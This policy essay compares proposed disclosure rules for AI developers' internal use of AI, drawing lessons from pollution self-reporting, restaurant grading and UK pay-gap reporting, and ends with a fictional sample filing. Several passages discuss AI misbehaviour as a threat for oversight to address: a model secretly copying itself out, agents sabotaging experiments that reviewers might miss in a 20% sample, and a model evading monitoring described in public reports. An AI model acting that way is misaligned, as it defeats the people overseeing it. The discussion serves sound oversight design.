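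In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared factories' reports of their own emissions with readings from the Environmental Protection Agency's air monitors. If factories in an area report that they have halved their emissions of a chemical, its concentration in the air nearby should also fall substantially. De Marchi and Hamilton found that when firms reported large drops, the monitors didn't always record similar ones.

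They also looked at the first digits of the numbers. In many sets of figures that range from very small to very large, low first digits are much more common than high ones. Benford's law gives the expected share for each digit *d*:

*share = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)*

About 30.1% of the numbers should start with 1, 17.6% with 2, and only 4.6% with 9. People who make up numbers tend to spread the first digits too evenly, so departing from this pattern can be a warning sign. The monitor readings followed the pattern, but the factories' reports for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not.

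Neither test proves that anyone lied. Wind can carry pollution away from a monitor, and the monitor also picks up pollution from sources that don't have to report. Honest estimates can fail the digit test, for example if many factories use the same formula or round their answers. But the study is good evidence that a reported improvement can be larger than the real one, even under a law that many people consider a success.

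Researchers can't easily repeat this study for AI. The digit test needs many numbers of very different sizes, but AI companies publish only a handful of percentages. There is also no device that can measure AI use from outside a company's offices the way an air monitor measures pollution. The closest substitute is an assessor who can inspect the company's records, but the company can usually decide how much of that evidence the public sees.

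### Which methods have firms used?

The evidence that a practice occurs is often much better than the evidence that a firm adopted it to avoid disclosure.

| Method | Does it happen? | Is it meant to avoid disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a decision | Yes, at SCHUFA | SCHUFA used the split to resist giving an explanation, but selling scores is its normal business |
| Nominal human review | Yes at Uber, according to a Dutch court; Cigna disputes the reports about its system | Unproven; former Cigna staff describe saving money as the aim |
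| Staying under a compute threshold | Yes, at Anthropic | No sign of it |
| Passing responsibility between vendor and customer | Workday argues that its customers decide; less evidence about customers | Unclear |
| Vague text and missing evidence | Yes, in AI companies' public documents | Partly, but safety and trade secrets are also reasons |
| Not measuring | Gaps in data exist | Mostly a fear |
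| Misreporting | Inaccurate reports are well documented for pollution | Unproven for pollution; mostly a fear for internal AI use |

Firms openly argue that a rule doesn't apply to them, and they publish claims that outsiders can't check. Capable models can also fall below a legal threshold without any attempt at evasion. But fears that developers will understate how much research AI does, mislabel their computing power or deliberately avoid risk assessments are still mostly predictions. Developers' incentives make these fears plausible, and few outsiders could catch a company doing any of these things.

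## What would a better disclosure rule contain, and what would it cost?

A better rule would leave firms fewer ways to avoid disclosure. In 2026, think tanks, campaigners and two AI companies published detailed proposals for AI developers, but none is law yet. The best evidence on what works comes from older laws that made restaurants and employers publish facts about themselves.

### Restaurant grades and pay gaps

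The economists Jin and Leslie studied Los Angeles County's restaurant grades in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). They measured the rise in hygiene scores and customers' shift towards better-graded restaurants by comparing cities within the county that made the grade cards compulsory at different times. They also compared hospital admissions for food-related illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and estimated that the grades had cut such admissions by 20%.

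That famous figure was probably wrong. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader repeated the analysis with more hospital data and with official reports of illness. They pointed out that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began. If an outbreak raises admissions from 100 to 125, their return to 100 is a 20% drop that grades did not cause. The original method also produced the same apparent effect in other southern counties, none of which had changed its grading.

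The rise in hygiene scores may also be less impressive than it looks, because a lenient inspector might raise an 89, which earns a B, to a 90, which earns an A.

British pay reporting has stronger evidence behind it. Since 2017, employers in Great Britain with at least 250 employees have had to publish a few standard figures every year, including the gap between men's and women's average hourly pay. Blundell (2021), in *Wage Responses to Gender Pay Gap Reporting Requirements*, compared employers just above the threshold with those just below it, before and after the law took effect, and found that it narrowed the gap by 1.6 percentage points. Duchini, Simion and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality* and found that reporting closed nearly a fifth of the gap.

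Both studies found that the gap narrowed mainly because employers held down men's pay, not because women's pay rose faster. This improved the published figure, but probably not in the way most supporters of the law had hoped.

The British rule is simpler than New York City's hiring law. Every covered employer calculates the same figures and files them on one government website, so anyone can compare employers. The duty to file depends on the number of staff, not on how much weight an employer gives to a score, so officials can work out who hasn't filed. But the British rule doesn't require an audit of the figures, and an AI rule should.

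The Los Angeles case shows why checks need independent data. Researchers could correct the claim about illness because hospitals keep records that don't depend on restaurants or inspectors.

### Confidential filings or public figures?

The most detailed plan for AI research comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI. It borrows from the quarterly and event reports that listed companies send to the SEC. Each large developer would file a confidential report every quarter on how far it has automated its research, and another within four business days of discovering a material change.

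The rule would rely mainly on figures that an examiner can check against company records, such as the share of computing power that AI uses to work autonomously in each of four broad categories of research. Softer estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI's work is worth, would only supplement these figures. Developers would also have to report how much of this autonomous work a person examined, and show that reviewers have enough time and information to judge the work and can step in before others rely on it.

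Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements and for failing to keep records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. Protecting truthful disclosure matters because New York City's hiring law leaves employers that disclose bad results worse off than those that disclose nothing.

The public would get much less, since ARI would require public summaries only for the category that covers safety, evaluation and oversight, plus a yearly government report that combines all the companies' figures. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) brought ARI's disclosure framework to a wider audience in Washington in October, as a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

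IFP generally prefers public disclosure. It wants companies to publish information on general AI progress, their models' research abilities, how far they have automated their own research, and how they manage the risks. It also wants them to publish the documents that describe how they intend their models to behave. It points out that openness used to be normal. In 2020, OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design and training data, and in 2022 Google published detailed findings on how computing power and data affect a model's abilities.

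IFP would make disclosure compulsory only for risk management, incidents and the documents on intended behaviour. Disclosing research metrics would stay voluntary, with employees and industry bodies pressing companies to share them.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all voluntarily published figures on automation, but each measured something different, and any of them could stop if the figures became embarrassing. IFP itself describes companies' automation of research as a matter of "extraordinary public interest", which is a good argument for requiring at least a few standard figures. ARI's plan would produce those figures but keep most of them from the public. A law could combine the two approaches by requiring companies to file everything in confidence and publish a handful of totals a few months later.

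### What should a report cover?

Charnock and colleagues sort the useful information about internal models into four categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on research benchmarks; internal models' share of the computing power used to run models |
| Usage | What tasks the models do; how long they work without human steering; how much of their work on training new models an expert reviews |
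| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors models; whether it has tried to fool its own monitors; results of tests for misbehaviour |
| Governance | Which uses the company bans; who has access; how it responds to worrying behaviour |

If a full report is too much, the proposal is to start with four questions. What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and how will it respond? How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public models? What safeguards apply? What share of changes to the training process do experts review, and how? The last question is probably the hardest to answer vaguely, because the answer has to include a number.

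Under the proposal, companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use of AI changes significantly. One alternative considered was to put the information in system cards, but a document tied to a release could miss internal work unrelated to the released model.

Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), care more about the company's argument than about a list of facts. They want a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. It would address both the threat of an AI that misbehaves of its own accord and the threat of a malicious employee. For each threat, the company would discuss means, motive and opportunity.

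To address the danger that a model secretly copies itself to an outside server, for example, a company could report evidence on the model's means, motive and opportunity. Evidence on means would include tests of whether the model can hack and hide what it is doing. Evidence on motive could include how it behaves when it seems that nobody is watching. Evidence on opportunity would cover the model's permissions and how well monitoring works. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments based on means to weaken as models improve, so a company that relies on its model not being capable enough will eventually need a better argument.

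Their standard covers any system that is riskier than every system the developer has released. If a new system undermines the existing safety case, the developer has 14 days to update the safety case. Otherwise, the developer files a quarterly report, which can be short if little has changed and can reuse recent test results.

Two of their smaller rules would be useful in any law. Companies would have to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain why they had left out any of the listed evidence. Without that explanation, readers can't tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. Requiring it would reduce null compliance inside a document, just as a signed "nothing to report" reduces it across companies.

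The standard has weak points. The developer decides whether its own safety case still holds. The scope could also shrink when a company releases a dangerous model, because the company no longer has to treat equally dangerous internal models as new risks.

A 14-day reporting deadline still lets staff use a model before anyone outside the company hears about it. METR's essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* recommends that companies test for dangerous capabilities before they let staff use a model widely. It also calls for more transparency about models that the public can't use, but acknowledges that this sometimes conflicts with security.

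METR's report on four companies opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A better disclosure law could also require every outside assessor to sign such a statement or explain why it can't. This would add only a sentence to each report and wouldn't reveal any secrets.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

Both companies published plans for federal law in June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would have developers publish reports on how they evaluate severe risks and how they track progress towards recursive self-improvement, by which it means AI speeding up AI development. Developers would also share measurements of that progress with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the US Department of Commerce that tests AI models. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically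 examine developers' measurements and their most capable internal models.

Under the plan, developers would report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". That might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face a month later, because OpenAI was still testing the models and had not released them. OpenAI also wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes public risk reports at least every six months. They would cover the models a company offers to customers and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. Every report would have to address four risks, including automated research. An outside evaluator would see the unredacted version and publish a review, including a view on whether the redactions were appropriate.

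Under a demanding test that Anthropic adds, someone who reads only the public information should be able to follow most of the reasoning and judge the risk much as someone who has seen everything would. The company's own disclosures may not pass, because it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about Anthropic's pace of progress.

The proposal is still much stronger than Anthropic's earlier one. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) asked for a published safety framework and a system card at each release, and argued that rules should stay "lightweight and flexible". It did not propose regular reports on internal models.

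The main plans compare as follows:

| Plan | How often companies report | Who sees figures on automated research | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | Quarterly, and within four business days of a material change | Government; the public sees a safety summary | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private ones |
| IFP | Not fixed | Everyone, if companies volunteer them | Mostly outside researchers |
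| OpenAI | Not fixed, with yearly audits | CAISI | Assessors certified by CAISI |
| Anthropic | Every six months | Everyone, with redactions | An independent evaluator |

A disclosure rule may be more likely to pass if it uses figures that companies already collect than if it needs new science. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review by the think tank CSIS of state laws and bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do had passed.

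### A sample filing

The filing below, for January to March 2027, follows ARI's approach. The company, Example Labs, is fictional. All the numbers are invented, as are all the categories of work except the last.

| Type of research work | Share of compute used by AI agents working alone, last quarter | The same, this quarter | Share of agents' work that a person reviewed this quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
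| Writing research code | 50% | 60% | 10% |
| Running experiments | 12% | 30% | 20% |
| Producing training data | 78% | 80% | 5% |
| Safety, evaluation and oversight | 19% | 20% | 80% |

The company adds three statements:

- It uses one internal model that is riskier than any it has released, and staff have had it since February 8.
- Staff spent 2,400 hours reviewing experiments.
- It has no incidents to report, and a named executive has signed to confirm this.

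The most important change is in experiments. Agents ran 1,000 last quarter and 3,000 this quarter. Staff reviewed 600 each quarter, so the share they reviewed fell from 60% to 20%. An official who saw only the number of reviews would have missed the drop.

Whether 20% is enough depends on how widespread any sabotage is. If agents had sabotaged 30 of the 3,000 experiments, a random 20% sample would almost certainly include at least one of them. If they had sabotaged only one, the sample would have an 80% chance of missing it. Reviewers would also have to recognise the sabotage when they saw it.

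The rule should require companies to report the time spent on review as well as the review rate. Staff at Example Labs spent an average of four hours on each experiment they reviewed. If the company had spread the same 2,400 hours over all 3,000 experiments, it could have reported a 100% review rate, but each experiment would have received only 48 minutes. A rule that required the rate alone would encourage companies to do this.

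A material-change filing can inform the government weeks before a quarterly report would. On Monday, February 8, Example Labs let its new model start experiments without approval. If that counted as a material change, the company would have to tell the government by Friday, February 12. If the company only had to disclose it in a quarterly report due on April 30, the government would hear about it 11 weeks later.

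The public summary would be much less useful. Under ARI's plan, it would cover only the last and most reassuring row of the table, where agents do a fifth of the work and people check most of it. The public wouldn't learn that agents had taken over far more of the experiments. If experiments use 60% of research compute, training data 20%, and the other two categories 10% each, the agents' overall share rose from about 30% to 42%. The public would learn a lot from seeing that total three months later, with very little benefit to competitors.

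### Trade secrets, rivals and theft

Companies will object that even percentages reveal strategy. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a competitor could learn that a company has started training a new model, or see it move computing power to internal research and rush to do the same. They suggest that companies give sensitive details to regulators first and publish them after a short delay, or publish rounded summaries.

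IFP replies that leading companies in the US and China probably know most of the industry's general technical figures already, so publishing them wouldn't change who is ahead. IFP would also let companies withhold particular breakthroughs that foreign rivals lack. The reply is convincing for figures like the ones in the sample filing. A rival who learns that agents use 30% of a company's computing power for experiments still doesn't know how to build those agents. The reply is less convincing on the danger of a race, since a rival can be frightened by what a company has done without knowing how it was done.

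A government office that holds confidential filings from every leading developer is an attractive target for spies. ARI wants the filings to be strongly secured and exempt from freedom of information requests. Regulators could lower the risk further by collecting only totals and reading the underlying records at the company, as bank examiners can.

Delaney and colleagues mention that a misbehaving AI might also read public reports. If a report describes in detail how the developer monitors the model, the model might learn to evade the monitoring. This is a good reason to keep descriptions of particular safeguards out of public reports, but not to hide how often people review the model's work.

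The secrecy objection will probably get stronger as automation advances. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the models that are best at coding and research for themselves. The most common reason they gave was that releasing the models would help competitors. The researchers disagreed about whether governments should set "red lines" for AI, but almost all favoured more transparency. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, so those who agreed may care more about the subject than most.

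### Paperwork and rushed reports

Charnock and colleagues say they haven't analysed what such a rule would cost developers, but a rough calculation suggests that large companies could easily afford it. If ten people worked on the filings full time and each cost $500,000 a year, the total would be $5 million a year, or 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 0.05% for one that takes in $10 billion.

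The staff time needed for checking is easier to estimate because METR has done it. Its study of Anthropic's progress took 27.5 person-weeks. Annual studies of five companies would take about 138 person-weeks, or roughly three full-time jobs, and quarterly studies would take about twelve full-time jobs. A company that resisted would require more work, but these staffing needs are small beside the 184 staff and $84 million a year that IFP wants for CAISI.

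The burden would be heavier for small companies. Khan's (2026) commentary on OpenAI's plan, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, compares audits and compulsory tests to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the leading developers. The plans by ARI and Anthropic avoid much of this burden with spending or revenue thresholds. OpenAI promises to protect start-ups but doesn't say where the threshold would be.

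Tying safety reports to product launches can also lower their quality. If a company can't launch until the report is done, everyone involved is under pressure to finish it quickly, and the safety staff have to drop other work. This timing also suggests that the danger starts at launch. A fixed quarterly date avoids both problems.

The four-day filing deadline could again lead companies to rush their reports. Charnock and colleagues worry that frequent triggers would tempt companies to report carelessly. The law could reduce this risk by requiring very little in the first four days, perhaps just what changed and when, and allowing the 14 days that Delaney and colleagues propose for a full explanation.

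A less obvious drawback is that companies may stop looking for problems. Charnock and colleagues note that a company that has to publish what it finds has a reason not to examine its own practices too closely. California's law has this flaw because developers summarise only the assessments they have carried out. A law that lists the figures every company must produce gives companies less opportunity to avoid disclosing problems by not looking for them.

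### Undefined terms and weak agencies

Khan's main complaint about OpenAI's plan is that it doesn't define its most important terms, including "severe risk," which determines what companies must test for and what whistleblowers can report. Khan compares this with a 2022 American law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after it passed, officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report.

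The permitted redactions are just as vague. Companies could withhold trade secrets and proprietary information, which Khan thinks could cover almost anything. The yearly audit wouldn't help, because it would check whether a company had followed its own framework, not whether its report was complete. Khan wants the law to specify:

- which fields a report must contain, and in how much detail
- how often companies must file, and where
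- who decides disputes over redactions
- that a regulator receives an unredacted copy

This is dull compared with arguments about superintelligence, but it is what made British pay reports comparable.

"Material change" needs a definition too. The law could set a numerical threshold, such as a rise of ten percentage points in any category since the last filing. Measuring from the last filing stops a company from splitting a big change into many small ones. But a company could still avoid reporting by stopping at nine points, so the law should also list events that always count as material, such as letting agents start experiments without approval.

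Even a simple percentage depends on an agreed accounting method. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) explains that there is no standard method for deciding which activities to count. If one company counts failed training runs as research and another leaves them out, their percentages aren't comparable. A regulator would have to choose one method for every company to follow, and even an imperfect one would be better than letting each company use its own.

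The threshold for coverage is also open to dispute. In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), ITIF, a technology policy think tank, objected that a model trained with a lot of computing power may be harmless while a more efficient one could be dangerous, and proposed thresholds based on performance instead. Performance is a better measure in principle, but a company can only measure it after building the model, whereas it can calculate computing power in advance. A rule that covered models meeting either threshold would catch more of them than a rule with only one.

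The US Department of Commerce rule that ITIF was criticising contained a good answer to null compliance. According to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, covered companies would have had to notify the government every quarter of large training runs and computing clusters, or confirm that they had nothing to report. A signed confirmation can be false, but requiring one makes silence a violation and gives investigators a statement to test. The department hadn't made the rule final by November 2024.

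None of this works if the agency is too weak to use the reports. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would test the most capable models before release but couldn't block them, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan points out that the agency's staffing limits how well such a rule can work. Khan adds that because there are only about five leading developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

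If Congress cancelled state laws before CAISI was ready, developers could face weaker rules than they do now. Either of two proposals would avoid this gap. Anthropic would let federal law replace state law only if the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own proposals, and ARI would let states keep stricter rules.

### Which parts would suit employers, insurers and banks?

Most of the sample filing has an equivalent for consequential decisions:

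| AI developer | Employer, insurer or bank |
|---|---|
| Agents' share of research compute | Share of decisions in which a tool scored, ranked or recommended someone |
| Share of agents' work that people review, and hours spent | Average time per review, and how often reviewers overrule the tool |
| Internal models riskier than any released | Name, vendor and purpose of each tool |
| Agents start experiments without approval | A tool starts to refuse people without review |
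| Signed statement that there is nothing to report | The same |

The review figures would be especially useful because they would help show whether the person who approves a tool's results really checks them. If an insurer reported that its doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal and overruled the software once in 10,000 cases, people could understand its process without leaked documents.

The signed statement would fix the biggest flaw in New York City's hiring law. If every employer with at least 250 staff had to file, including those that use no tools, researchers could tell employers that say they have nothing to disclose from those that have ignored the law. The form should also ask about any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer gives it. Otherwise, employers could lawfully tick "none" by reducing a tool's weight.

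Firms should also report results, since a tool's name doesn't show whether it treats people fairly. A lender could tell its regulator how many applicants it accepted and refused in each age group, figures that refusal letters omit. Employers could publish impact ratios for human recruiters next to those for their software, so that applicants can compare them. As with pay gaps, a firm might improve its ratio simply by rejecting more people from the favoured group, so it should also publish how many people it selected.

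Other parts of the developers' rule don't suit employers. Computing power is almost useless as a measure of a hiring tool's effects, because a tool running on an ordinary server can reject thousands of people. A four-day deadline would be excessive for most employers, and an annual form, updated before a new tool goes live, would be enough. Listed companies could disclose some of this information in the annual AI section that Strauss and colleagues propose, if the SEC dropped the materiality test for that section.

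Banks and insurers could send the sensitive figures to the examiners they already have. Employers have no such examiner, so their main figures would have to be public, ideally on one website. Small employers could be exempt if their vendors filed instead. Workday was able to give a court a list of customers that had switched on certain AI features, and a law could require every vendor of hiring software to send a regulator such a list each year.
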